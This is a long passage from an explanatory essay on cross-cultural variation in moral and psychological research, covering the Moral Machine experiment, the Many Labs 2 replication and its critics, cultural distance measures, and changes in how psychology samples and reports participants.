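The largest study of moral preferences used an online game called the Moral Machine. The brakes of a driverless car fail, and the player decides whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

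Each session had 13 dilemmas. The groups could differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The program also varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. Because it combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate each feature's effect separately.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Since one group always had to die, they must have spared the young in about 75% of decisions and the old in about 25%.

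In the researchers' charts, each country's preference for sparing the young lies roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that players spared the young in about 70% to 80% of decisions, depending on the country. The preference for sparing women varied more relative to its size, from about zero to 0.3, or from 50% to 65% of decisions. Some of this variation is noise, because the smallest national samples had just over 100 players. If each played one session, chance alone could shift a country's figure for age by about 0.1 in either direction.

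Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The same clusters appeared among players who used only the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so translation does not explain them.

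The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in their moderate preference for sparing people who were crossing legally. These comparisons are relative, since the researchers put every preference on a common scale before sorting the countries. Eastern players, for example, still chose the young more often than the old.

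The differences between countries also correlated with their culture and institutions. Players in more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Countries that resembled the United States in their answers to a large survey of values and beliefs also tended to resemble it in the game. The correlation was 0.49 across 72 countries, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

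### Volunteers and forced choices

The players were volunteers, mostly young and male, and all of them had internet access. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample does not represent any country's population, and say that policymakers should not take the results as the final word, but they note that the game's clusters resemble those found in earlier surveys. Nearly half a million players also reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed the direction of a preference; both men and women preferred to spare women, for example. This makes it less likely that an excess of young men created the main preferences, but it is not evidence about people who never go online.

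Other research suggests that people besides such volunteers are also willing to sacrifice a few people to save more. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a Nicaraguan farming community readily accepted this in trolley problems, the thought experiments on which the Moral Machine is based. The team behind the Moral Machine later used trolley problems in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. In every country, participants found it more acceptable to divert a trolley onto one person than to push someone in front of it, although the level of acceptance differed between countries.

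Another objection is that players had to choose who would die and could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people that option in several studies, and most took it. They conclude that the apparent wish for cars to favour women, the young and the rich comes from the forced choice.

Awad and colleagues (2020) replied that players could have expressed indifference by ignoring age. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the averages. Awad and colleagues also argued that a direct question about equality has its own problems. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* reports their point that the option can sound very different depending on how a researcher words it. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" is an attractive wording, but other wordings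 are also accurate.

The preference for saving the young in the Moral Machine is too consistent to be an accident of the game's design. But a player who thinks cars should ignore age may still save the child to break the tie, because the game requires an answer. The 75% figure measures how often players chose the young, not how strongly they felt or whether they wanted a law requiring cars to do the same.

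### Common preferences and justified ones

Even a perfect survey could not settle what a driverless car ought to do. In 2017, a German government commission published ethical rules for automated driving. One rule puts human life above animal life, which agrees with the game's results. Another forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. The game's 40 million decisions cannot refute that rule, because the commission was not describing what most people prefer.

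Awad and colleagues accept this. They say policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know it, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. This is a sensible reason to collect preferences, though it concerns whether people will accept a rule, not whether the rule is right. Researchers similarly disagree about whether language models should follow people's preferences at all.

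Moral Machine players in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high status, such as executives, over people of low status, such as the homeless. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed local opinion would protect the poor least in the countries where they are already furthest behind. A preference could be unjust even if people in every country shared it.

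## Many Labs 2: how much results vary between countries

A multi-site replication, in which many laboratories in different places repeat one experiment with the same protocol, can test how much an ordinary finding varies between countries, which the famous cases do not show. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 published findings this way with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Its results are the best evidence that participants' nationality often matters less than critics of WEIRD samples suggest.

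### One protocol in 36 countries

The team invited nominations for findings to replicate and received more than 100. They preferred often-cited findings that a laboratory could test quickly on adults through a web browser. They deliberately mixed findings that seemed to differ between populations with others that nobody expected to differ. They do not claim that the 28 findings they chose represent psychology as a whole.

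Many Labs 2 divided the findings into two sets that each took about half an hour, and most laboratories ran one set. Each finding was therefore tested in about 60 samples, with a median of 99 people per sample. Laboratories translated the materials where necessary, had them translated back as a check, and converted prices into local currency. Reviewers approved the protocols before anyone collected data. Of the 125 samples, 39 came from the United States, and the average participant was 22 or 23 years old.

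With all the samples combined, 14 of the 28 findings showed a clear effect in the original direction. Researchers usually express the size of such an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The median *d* was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

| Finding | Original *d* | Many Labs 2 *d* | Variation beyond chance |
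|---|---|---|---|
| People call a harmful side effect intentional, but not a helpful one | 1.45 | 1.75 | 93% |
| Diverting a runaway train onto one person is more acceptable than pushing someone in front of it | 2.50 | 1.35 | 54% |
| People overestimate how many others would choose as they do (supermarket story) | 0.99 | 1.18 | 16%* |
| A $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 65% |
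| People will travel to save $5 on a cheap item but not on a costly one | 1.08 | 0.40 | 6%* |
| Copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more attractive | 1.02 | 0.00 | 22%* |
| A font that is hard to read improves reasoning | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0%* |

*\*Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.*

Narrow original samples do not explain most of the failures, because the findings that failed generally did so in Western samples too. The small size of the original studies is a likelier cause. For example, the original study of cleaning products had 27 participants, and the replication had 7,001.

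### What heterogeneity means

Even if an effect is equally strong everywhere, laboratories will get different results by chance. Suppose its true size is 0.35 and each laboratory tests 100 people, 50 in each condition. About 95% of the laboratories will report an effect between −0.05 and 0.75, so one may find nothing and another a large effect. Heterogeneity is the variation that remains after allowing for chance, which means that the true effect is larger in some places than in others.

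Klein and colleagues measured this variation in three ways. The *Q* test checks whether the results are more spread out than chance would explain, and for 11 of the 28 findings they were. *I*² estimates the percentage of the variation that is not due to chance, and it was at least 50% for ten findings. *Tau* estimates how far the true effects typically lie from their average. It was 0.24 for one finding, about 0.10 for eight, and near zero for the other 19. The true effects must still differ slightly for some of those 19, since four had an *I*² between 43% and 65%, which is impossible if the true effects are identical.

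Fourteen of the findings failed to replicate, and including them makes the results look more uniform than they are, because an effect that does not exist anywhere cannot vary. Of the 14 that did replicate, nine varied more than chance would explain, compared with two of the 14 that failed. The usual summary, that psychological effects hardly vary between samples, is therefore too simple. The effects that varied usually kept the same direction, though, and the largest effects appeared in nearly every sample.

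Klein and colleagues also report that a laboratory's result was much easier to predict from the finding it tested than from the sample it used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between results was 0.78 for the same finding in different samples, but only 0.004 for different findings in the same sample.

This comparison is less informative than it seems because the average effects ranged from about zero to 1.8, and even a substantial difference between countries looks small beside that range. The 0.004 also reflects only whether some samples produce generally stronger effects. If one effect is unusually strong in India and another is unusually weak there, the two cancel out.

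### WEIRD and less WEIRD samples

To see whether culture explained the variation, Klein and colleagues gave each country a score. They rated it as Western or not and as developed or not, then averaged these ratings with international indices of education, industry and democracy. Henrich had warned against this kind of scale. They called the 86 samples above the mean "WEIRD" and the other 39 "less WEIRD". Klein and colleagues described this analysis as exploratory.

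Many Labs 2 reports that 13 of the 14 successful findings were about equally strong in the WEIRD samples and the others. That overstates the similarity for at least one finding, where the effect was 0.95 in the WEIRD samples and 0.56 in the others. After correction for the number of comparisons, three of the 28 findings differed significantly between the groups.

Four of the original studies had reported a cultural difference, and three of those differences did not reappear in the expected form. In one of these three studies, participants read an essay about the death penalty and then learned that the writer had been told which side to take. People tend to think the writer believes the essay anyway. The original study found a much larger effect among 58 Americans (2.47) than among 49 Japanese (0.74). In Many Labs 2, the effect was 1.81 in WEIRD samples and 1.84 in less WEIRD ones.

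Another study had found that Indians, unlike Americans, were less likely to describe an action as a choice if it was personal than if it involved other people. Klein and colleagues found no such tendency among 122 participants at Indian universities, but found a small one in the WEIRD samples.

The third study examined how people sort objects. An object can share one feature, such as a long stem, with every member of a group, or it can resemble the group overall. In the original study, East Asians relied on the single feature when asked which group an object belonged to, and on overall resemblance when asked which group it was most similar to. European Americans relied on the single feature for both questions. In Many Labs 2, people in both groups of samples changed their approach depending on the question, and those in WEIRD samples changed it more.

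These results call for some caution because the less WEIRD group combined many countries and only one of the 125 samples was Japanese, so the essay comparison did not repeat the original one. The original sorting study was also mainly about differences between cultures on the same question, which Klein and colleagues did not test. But reports of cultural differences often come from small studies, which can mislead about differences between populations just as they can about people in general.

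The difference that did reappear came from a task in which participants marked where a rich or a poor person might live on a map of an imaginary city. Americans put the rich person further north (1.03), while people in Hong Kong put the rich person further south (−0.55). This is because the wealthy tend to live in the south in Hong Kong and more often in the north in American cities. The average across all samples was 0.40, which describes neither group.

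### Who was missing

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, dispute what the WEIRD comparison can show. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2010 review, so it has a stake in the answer. In an exploratory analysis, the team found that 50 of 403 articles citing Many Labs 2 did so in connection with culture or WEIRD samples.

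They mainly object that the study recruited similar people in different countries. The laboratories found participants at universities and on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and 39% of all participants were in the United States. Students in Lagos and Ohio have all spent years in classrooms and know how to fill in an online questionnaire. Hardly any of the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school could have taken part, and no small-scale society did. The study cannot contradict the low ultimatum offers among the Machiguenga or the results of unschooled children in Kunene, because it included nobody like either group.

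The country scores also produced some odd groupings. They put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden but not Uruguay, and South Africa in the same group as China and India. The American University of Sharjah counted as not rich, even though it has gold-plated pillars. A laboratory's location didn't always match its participants' background, either. About 16% of all participants were born in another country, and the share was far higher at some sites, reaching 61% in the United Arab Emirates.

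If a score groups unlike countries together, averaging may hide a real difference between cultures. This objection would be more serious if the samples had covered a wide range of cultures. To check whether they did, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a measure of how far apart two countries are culturally.

### Cultural distance

Michael Muthukrishna, a member of the team, had published the measure with other colleagues in 2020. It adapts the fixation index from population genetics, which measures the share of genetic variation that lies between populations rather than within them. Muthukrishna and his colleagues replaced genes with answers to the 2005 and 2010 waves of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, beliefs and practices.

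For one yes-or-no question, the calculation is

cultural distance = variance between populations ÷ total variance

Suppose 80% of people say yes in one country and 40% in another, and the two countries count equally. The average is 60%, or 0.6. Each country is 0.2 from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.2², or 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, which is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The distance between the countries is the variance between them divided by the total variance, 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if the same share said yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no. The full measure combines many questions.

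Even when two countries differ by 40 percentage points on a question, five-sixths of the variation lies within them. A small distance can therefore represent a large difference of opinion. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give the distance between the United States and Germany as 0.069. On a single question with an average of 50%, that would mean about 63% saying yes in one country and 37% in the other. The countries furthest from the United States have distances of about 0.3, which on the same question would mean about 77% and 23%.

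The sites in Many Labs 2 had an average distance from the United States of only 0.055, less than Germany's. The American sites presumably count as zero, which lowers the average. Without them it would be about 0.08, slightly more than Germany's. Although Many Labs 2 covered many countries, 91% of its samples came from countries with a distance below 0.15, which is half of the worldwide range.

Cultural distance has an advantage over a score built from the WEIRD acronym because it is based on people's survey answers in each country. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers can use it to plan where to recruit, and can measure distance from any country, not only the United States. But it describes the average person in a country, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the students in a particular laboratory are typical. It also depends on the questions asked.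 People in two countries may disagree about religion but see the Müller-Lyer illusion equally strongly, or agree about religion but differ in how many years their children spend at school.

A country's distance from the United States also doesn't show the direction of the difference, so two countries may both lie 0.15 from the United States and be far from each other. Five of the 36 countries in Many Labs 2 had no score. Any fault in the survey affects the measure, including questions that people in different countries understand differently.

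### Whether the study could have detected a difference

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated studies with the same mix of countries as Many Labs 2. They assumed that an effect weakens steadily as a country's distance from the United States grows:

effect in a country = effect in the US × (1 − *c* × distance ÷ greatest distance)

Here *c* is the strength of cultural influence. If *c* is 0, the effect is the same everywhere, and if *c* is 1, it disappears in the most distant country. If the American effect is 0.35 and *c* is 1, the effect in a country halfway along the scale would be 0.175.

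In 1,000 simulated studies of an effect this size, the comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD samples detected even this strong influence only 28% of the time. When the effect was only halved in the most distant country, the comparison detected the influence 4% of the time. So for effects of ordinary size, the lack of a significant difference in Many Labs 2 is almost no evidence that culture does not matter.

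Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go further and suggest that the results of Many Labs 2 are consistent with culture having at least a moderate influence. The study found a difference for three of 28 findings (11%), a higher rate than in their simulation of a moderate influence. This argument is unconvincing because larger effects make differences easier to detect, and two of the three findings had average effects of 0.86 and 1.75. The simulation behind the 11% comparison used an effect of 0.35, and even their wider simulations went no higher than 0.7. In the simulations, culture is also the only reason results differ between laboratories.

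The same point limits their criticism of the original study. Eight of the 14 findings that replicated had effects above 0.7, and Many Labs 2 was a much better test for these. In the essay experiment, the true effect in the less WEIRD samples probably lay between 1.74 and 1.94. If it had been half as strong there as in the WEIRD samples, Klein and colleagues would almost certainly have detected the difference. Low statistical power does little to explain results like this one, but the narrow range of people sampled still helps explain them.

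### The reanalysis

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the original data in a preregistered study. They replaced the two groups with each country's cultural distance from the United States, a measure that doesn't rely on the WEIRD acronym or a crude split at the mean. The estimated influence of culture generally rose a little. It was significant for two of the four findings where theory and earlier evidence had led them to expect an influence, and for two others where no earlier evidence had suggested one.

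When they used participants' countries of birth, they found no significant influence on any finding. But that analysis left out 1,735 people from countries with too few participants, which removed much of the sample's variety. The team concludes that the reanalysis did not change the substance of the original results. This is a useful admission from researchers who expected culture to matter. They add that no reanalysis can recover differences between people whom the laboratories never recruited.

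In an exploratory analysis of the American samples, migrants differed from people born in the United States on 12 of 23 findings. The analysis appears to have tested whether migrants gave different answers on average, not whether the effect was weaker or stronger among them. The distinction matters for the dispute because two groups can differ in their average answers and still show the same effect. For example, migrants might rate both a scarf and a coat as more generous gifts than other Americans do, and still rate the scarf above the coat by the same margin.

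In a 2024 commentary, *The Moderating Role of Culture in the Generalizability of Psychological Phenomena*, the same team cites a large literature that traces psychological variation to local environments and social norms. On this view, researchers should predict which effects will vary and where, then choose sites based on those predictions. Many Labs 2 could not do this because it relied on laboratories that volunteered.

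### When a narrow sample was a fair guide

Most of the findings in Many Labs 2 come from comparing answers to two versions of a task that differ in one detail, such as whether a side effect is harmful or helpful. For these comparisons, a large sample from one Western country has usually been a fair guide to the direction of the effect among students and internet users elsewhere, but a less reliable guide to its size.

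The ultimatum game is different because its best-known result is the average share that people offer. That average depends on everything players bring to the experiment, including local rules about money and strangers. Much of this influence cancels out when a study measures the difference between two conditions within the same group, so the results of the economic games and Many Labs 2 can both be right.

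Contrasts do not always generalize, however. Barrett and colleagues compared judgments of deliberate and accidental harm and found almost no difference in Yasawa. Their study included villages in Fiji and Namibia, where no Many Labs 2 laboratory recruited. Results from narrow samples have also generalized poorly when a task draws on skills that people learn at school, as card sorting and backward span seem to do.

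The imaginary city suggests why the number of countries is not enough by itself. An American researcher who tested only Americans might have concluded that people associate wealth with the north. The data from Hong Kong contradict that, but both groups may have followed the same rule, which could be universal, that an unfamiliar city is probably laid out like one's own. Across all the samples, participants who said that the rich lived in the north of their home town placed the rich person further north on the map, with an effect of 0.99.

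## What psychology changed after 2010, and who made the corrections

Psychologists quickly took up the argument of "The weirdest people in the world?" (2010). Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) report in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* that the paper has more than 17,000 citations, and that psychological societies have since set up task forces and written new guidelines. Several teams have counted the samples in journals to try to find out whether psychologists also recruited different people.

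### Who takes part now

*The neglected 95% revisited*, by Arnett and two colleagues, repeats his count for 2014 to 2018, using 3,447 articles from the same six American journals. In *Toward a psychology of Homo sapiens*, Rad, Martingano and Ginges (2018) examined *Psychological Science*, a leading general journal. Petrutiu and colleagues examined quantitative research in five British Psychological Society journals. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined 1,217 studies published in six leading psychology journals in 2024.

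| Count | Journals | Published | American samples | All Western samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnett | Six American | 2003–2007 | 68% | 96% |
| *The neglected 95% revisited* | The same six | 2014–2018 | 62% | About 93% |
| Rad and colleagues | *Psychological Science* | 2014 | 58%* | 94%* |
| Petrutiu and colleagues | Five British | 2021–2023 | 18% | 68%† |
| Martingano and colleagues | Six leading journals | 2024 | 59% | – |

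*\*Of the samples whose origin the articles stated.*

*†Another 13% of samples had no stated country.*

The American share of samples fell from 68% to 62% in about a decade and was 59% in 2024. If the journals in these three counts are comparable, the share is falling by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, Americans would still supply half of the samples in the early 2040s.

Europe accounted for most of the change between Arnett's two counts, rising from 13% to 17% of samples. Asia rose from 3% to 4%, while Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each stayed at 1% or less. These four regions, known as the majority world, hold most of humanity but supplied only 4–5% of samples. Henrich said in Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* that recent numbers showed no shift in the diversity of samples. He was nearly right about the majority world,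 but not about the American share.

*WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* reports that Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies are almost absent from psychology's research database. Researchers already compare Americans with East Asians often, and more of these comparisons would add no data on the missing societies.

Psychologists changed the kind of people they recruited more than the countries they recruited from. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, students made up 67% of American samples in Arnett's first count and 39% in the second. They were largely replaced by workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, who made up 43% of the journal's American samples. These workers tend to be younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than other Americans, so psychologists replaced one convenient group with another that is only somewhat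 more varied. Studies focusing mainly on American ethnic minorities fell from 23% to 15% in the six journals.

Meta-analyses are likely to change even more slowly, because they pool old studies with new ones. Górski's (2026) conference poster, *The Weird Essence. Evidence of Cultural Bias In Psychological Meta-Analyses*, covers 322 meta-analyses that *Psychological Bulletin* published between 1988 and 2023. WEIRD countries supplied 92% of the samples and 98% of the authors.

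### Why the counts are not like for like

The teams handled missing information differently. When an article did not report where its participants lived, Arnett and his colleagues assumed they lived in the authors' country if all the authors worked in the same one. Rad and colleagues based their percentages only on articles that gave the information, as Singal (2018) reports in *Psychology research is still fixated on a tiny fraction of humans*. Petrutiu and colleagues kept samples with no reported country in their total. Leaving out these samples and a few large datasets would have raised the Western share in the British journals from 68% to 78%.

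The British and American journals also differ in where their samples came from. The majority world, as defined for the American journals, supplied 14.2% of samples in the British journals, about three times its share in the American ones. China alone supplied 6.8%. Petrutiu and colleagues report that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%, but that figure isn't comparable with the American share. Half of it came from Eastern Europe, which is not part of the majority world, and it leaves out Asia, which supplied another 9.9%.

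Results also depend on what counts as one sample. Arnett's method counts each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counts as half American. When his team counted every sample separately, the American share in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rose from 60% to 74%, while the share in the other journals barely changed. Petrutiu and colleagues counted a study once for each country it covered, which gives one survey in 30 countries as much weight as 30 single-country studies.

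These differences make it unwise to rank journals by a few percentage points. They do not change the broader conclusion, since even by the most favourable of these figures, only about a seventh of the samples came from the majority world.

### Stating the limits of a finding

The easiest remedy is to state whom a finding applies to. In 2017, the psychologist Daniel Simons and two colleagues proposed that every research article include a statement of "constraints on generality", in which the authors say which population they expect their result to apply to, and why. Psychologists who tested memory in Ohio students, for example, might say they expect the same result among other adults who have been to school, but have no grounds for extending it to people who have not.

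According to Singal, over 72% of abstracts in *Psychological Science* in 2014 gave no information about the population sampled. Over 85% of the studies did not discuss the possible effects of culture and context, and about 84% did not recommend testing the finding in another culture.

The Society for Personality and Social Psychology now publishes *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, which asks authors to give any evidence or theory that bears on whether a result will vary with the sample. But Patricia Bauer, then the incoming editor of *Psychological Science*, told Undark "I don't like requirements" and was reluctant to make such sections compulsory.

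*Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, a preprint on 728 articles in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, nonetheless reports that authors increasingly limited their claims to what their samples supported. It found little progress in the geographic or cultural range of participants. The journal was changing in other ways during those years, so the preprint cannot show that statements of generality caused this change in authors' claims.

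A statement of limits is useful only if researchers can tell roughly where the limits lie. Schmidt, Silverstein and Chartier, in *Researcher Predictions of Effect Generalizability Across Global Samples*, found only one earlier study of this ability, which asked researchers whether findings in management research would hold in data from other periods. The researchers expected 57% of the findings to hold, and 55% did, but they were much worse at predicting which ones. The correlation between their predictions and the outcomes was only about 0.26, across roughly two dozen findings.

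Schmidt and colleagues plan to test how well researchers can predict where psychological effects will appear. Before four international projects begin collecting data, they will ask researchers how likely each effect is to appear in each region and how large it will be. *Can psychology researchers predict which effects will generalise across cultures?* (Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2023) records that the plan was accepted before any of the data existed. If researchers predict badly, a confident statement about where a finding applies could mislead readers as easily as a claim that it applies everywhere.

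### Reporting who took part

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued reporting standards for race, ethnicity and culture in 2023. Martingano and colleagues checked the 2024 studies against these standards and found that compliance varied widely between journals. Almost all the studies justified their choice of sample, but far fewer analysed diversity within it.

The near-universal justifications are weaker evidence of reform than they seem. Rad and colleagues had proposed that authors explain why they chose a population, and accepted that convenience would sometimes be the reason. Every author in a journal could therefore comply without recruiting different participants.

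Martingano and colleagues also found that researchers describe their participants much better than in 2014, though they still often omit race, ethnicity, education and socioeconomic status. Reporting differs sharply between branches of psychology. Petrutiu and colleagues found that socioeconomic status was reported 97% of the time in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology* but only 8% of the time in the *British Journal of Psychology*.

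Some authors leave out details about their participants for statistical reasons. Bauer told Undark that she sometimes advises students not to include information that would lead a reviewer to ask for an analysis by subgroup, because their studies are too small for it. Henrich called this advice "grim". Dividing a sample into three equal groups does make the margin of error for each group about 1.7 times as wide as for the full sample. But leaving out the information prevents anyone from later combining several small studies to analyze subgroups, which is often the only affordable way to learn about them.

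Reporting rules can also reflect one country's practices. *The neglected 95% revisited* notes that American psychologists usually report ethnicity and European psychologists rarely do. France and many other European countries restrict the collection of such data by law, and researchers there often regard the categories as inaccurate. A reporting standard that suits American samples may therefore be unlawful or uninformative in France. Arnett and his colleagues suggest collecting several measures of social background, chosen to suit the study's topic.

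### Testing people in more places

The Psychological Science Accelerator is a network of laboratories on all six populated continents that selects studies and runs them together. According to Undark, its first study had more than 11,000 participants in 41 countries and repeated a 2008 experiment on how people judge strangers' faces. Later projects have had as many as 25,718 participants. ManyBabies applies the same approach to infant research, in which a single laboratory can usually test only small numbers of babies.

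Schmidt and colleagues report that in the Accelerator's studies of faces and moral judgment, effects generalized across world regions for only some outcomes and analyses. The network exists to find results like this, which neither a single laboratory nor a count of samples could have produced. The four projects in Schmidt and colleagues' plan will recruit from communities as well as universities, which would answer part of the criticism of Many Labs 2.

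Researchers still cannot easily reach people who live far from any university. In rural Bangladesh and Indonesia, a team failed to reproduce social discounting, the tendency to be less generous towards people one feels less close to. Research in such places, like the 15-society study of economic games, usually depends on someone who already knows the language and has the community's trust.

Researchers with long-term field sites return to the communities they know, so the same few peoples appear in many studies. The Tsimane took part in the major studies of economic games, personality, executive function and moral judgment, and the Himba in those of illusions, executive function and moral judgment. Psychologists could come to treat the few thousand people who live near an established field site as representative of everyone outside the industrialized world, much as they once treated American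 students as representative of everyone.

Collaborating with local psychologists would spread the work more widely. According to *The neglected 95% revisited*, Americans made up an estimated 80% of the world's psychologists in the 1980s but now make up only a fifth to a quarter. Many potential partners work at public universities in the majority world, though they tend to have heavier teaching loads and less research funding. The article recommends that joint teams combine imported tests with locally developed ones.

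### What the journals left alone

In 2008, Arnett made five proposals for American psychology, and his later article follows up on each. He had asked journals to appoint more editors from abroad. In 2008, all eight editors of the six journals worked at American universities. In 2018, seven did, and the eighth worked in Canada. Americans held 82% of editorial board places in both years, and in 2018 no board member worked in Africa or the Middle East. Arnett had also suggested a special issue with editors and authors from outside the United States, but none of the six journals published one. His team found no sign of the mentoring scheme he wanted for authors abroad.

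Teaching changed more. The share of American degree programmes offering a course in multicultural or cross-cultural psychology rose from 33% in 2005 to 66% in 2014, but fewer than 10% of programmes required it. Funding for international research also seems to have improved slightly.

Arnett and his colleagues made a rough check of whether deliberate efforts to increase diversity work. The Society for Research in Child Development had adopted diversity as a goal, held a conference on African contributions to the field and published special sections on other countries. In 2018, 59% of first authors in its journal, *Child Development*, worked in the United States. The share was indistinguishable from that in *Developmental Psychology*, whose publisher had apparently done less. Two journals are too few to settle the question, but the result gives little support to the idea that special sections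 alone will change who publishes.

Rad and colleagues proposed a stronger target, that at least half of published papers include non-WEIRD participants. Bauer told Undark that she could not reach a target that high, but that keeping it in mind would affect what she did.

Psychologists changed their research practices under pressure from the replication crisis. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023) point out in *Psychology's Weird Problems* that the 2010 argument about WEIRD samples came just before this crisis, in which researchers discovered that many published findings did not reappear in new experiments. In the best-known test, 97 of 100 original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 of the replications did. Within a few years, journals were awarding badges to authors who published their data or registered their hypotheses in advance, and many laboratories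 had joined large replication projects.

These reforms sometimes made it harder to study neglected groups. Journals began to expect larger samples, which are cheap to recruit online but expensive to recruit in a remote village. Will Gervais of the University of Kentucky told Undark that 20 poor online studies would advance his career more than one large cross-cultural study. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs think it tempting but short-sighted to fix replication first and recruit more widely later, because they believe a narrow range of participants, theories and methods helped cause the replication crisis. Many Labs 2 gives only limited support to the claim about participants, since the findings that failed to replicate there generally failed in Western samples too.

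Other psychologists think the demand for broader samples has gone too far. Sherman's *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research* (2024) defends a critical role for convenience samples. As Tversky and Kahneman's work illustrates, such samples can show that something occurs in human minds at all, but not how common or strong it is elsewhere.

### Who found the errors

Most of the researchers behind the main corrections worked at Western universities. Henrich and his two co-authors were at the University of British Columbia in Canada when they coined the label "WEIRD". Arnett worked at Clark University in the United States, and the two colleagues who repeated his count with him worked in Switzerland. Kroupin is at the London School of Economics.

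Several of the people who made the corrections worked across the boundary between psychology and another discipline. Henrich (2024) lists his affiliation in *WEIRD* as Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, not its psychology department. Economists worked with field researchers on the 15-society study. The 1966 study of illusions, which made a famous claim of cultural difference, combined anthropology with psychology, as did Amir and Firestone's challenge to it, which is the strongest case against that claim.

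Young psychologists may recognize an error in their field but be unable to run the study that would correct it. Sarah Gaither of Duke University studies how people assign others to racial categories, and most research on that subject had used predominantly white participants. She told Undark that non-white participants see multiracial faces very differently. But she lacked tenure and needed to publish often, so she spent more of her time on studies of mostly white samples recruited online.

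These researchers' university affiliations do not show where they grew up. Džanko, Cisłak and Formanowicz (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own count of authors in *WEIRD psychological science*, which classes a psychologist who trained in Lagos and works in Boston as WEIRD. The affiliations show that people inside Western institutions could find the errors, but some of those people may have come from non-Western backgrounds, and a more varied profession might have found the errors sooner.

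### Whether a researcher's background matters

*Why Has Personality Psychology Played an Outsized Role in the Credibility Revolution?* argues that a more varied group of scholars would ask a broader range of questions, because people tend to study what they find interesting or puzzling. It also argues that critics who share an author's blind spots are less likely to notice a flaw, because people tend to overlook assumptions that everyone around them shares.

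Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs identify some of these shared assumptions. Psychologists usually look for explanations inside the individual and expect a good finding to hold for everyone. Their experiments often resemble school tests, in which a researcher sets a problem and the participant dutifully solves it. The card-sorting task in Kunene was one such test. Someone who has spent twenty years in classrooms may not notice that obeying an arbitrary rule is a skill.

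These assumptions come from professional training as well as from upbringing. The historian Kurt Danziger, whom Undark cites, found that psychologists customarily played down the social identity of the people they tested and presented them simply as experimental subjects. Many had a respectable motive. Earlier scientists had invented deep differences between groups to support racism, so after the Second World War scholars preferred to stress what people share. Students from any country can learn this custom as part of their training.

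Hiring researchers from more countries may therefore change less than its supporters hope. Syed and Kathawalla (2022) distinguish the diversity of researchers, of samples and of theoretical perspectives. A laboratory in Nairobi that gives Kenyan students a translated American questionnaire makes researchers and samples more diverse but adds little theoretical diversity. The ultimatum game and the 1966 study also suggest that researchers can learn to notice variation by living among people who behave in unexpected ways. Henrich discovered that the Machiguenga made low offers, although he had not grown up among them.

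It is harder to know what he and others failed to ask. Researchers identified *qeirat* by starting from what mattered to Iranians. An outsider could have done the same, but one with a working questionnaire and no experience of Iran would have had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Psychologists evidently tend to study the people around them. In *The neglected 95% revisited*, each region's share of samples is close to its share of authors. Of the journals and journal sections counted, the personality section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the smallest share of American first authors, at 48%, and drew 13% of its samples from outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, about twice the average. A journal with authors in more places will therefore probably have participants in more places.

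These figures do not show whether researchers in different countries would reach different conclusions about the same people. To find out, researchers could give the same data to teams in several countries and compare their interpretations. They could also have local and visiting experimenters run the same protocol in the same village, with participants randomly assigned to experimenters. Schmidt and colleagues' study of predictions comes close to this question. It will examine whether expertise, experience, confidence, open-mindedness, intellectual humility or involvement in a project makes researchers better at judging where an effect will hold. Their hypotheses do not include the country a researcher works in or comes from.

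## Survey tests of whose values language models express

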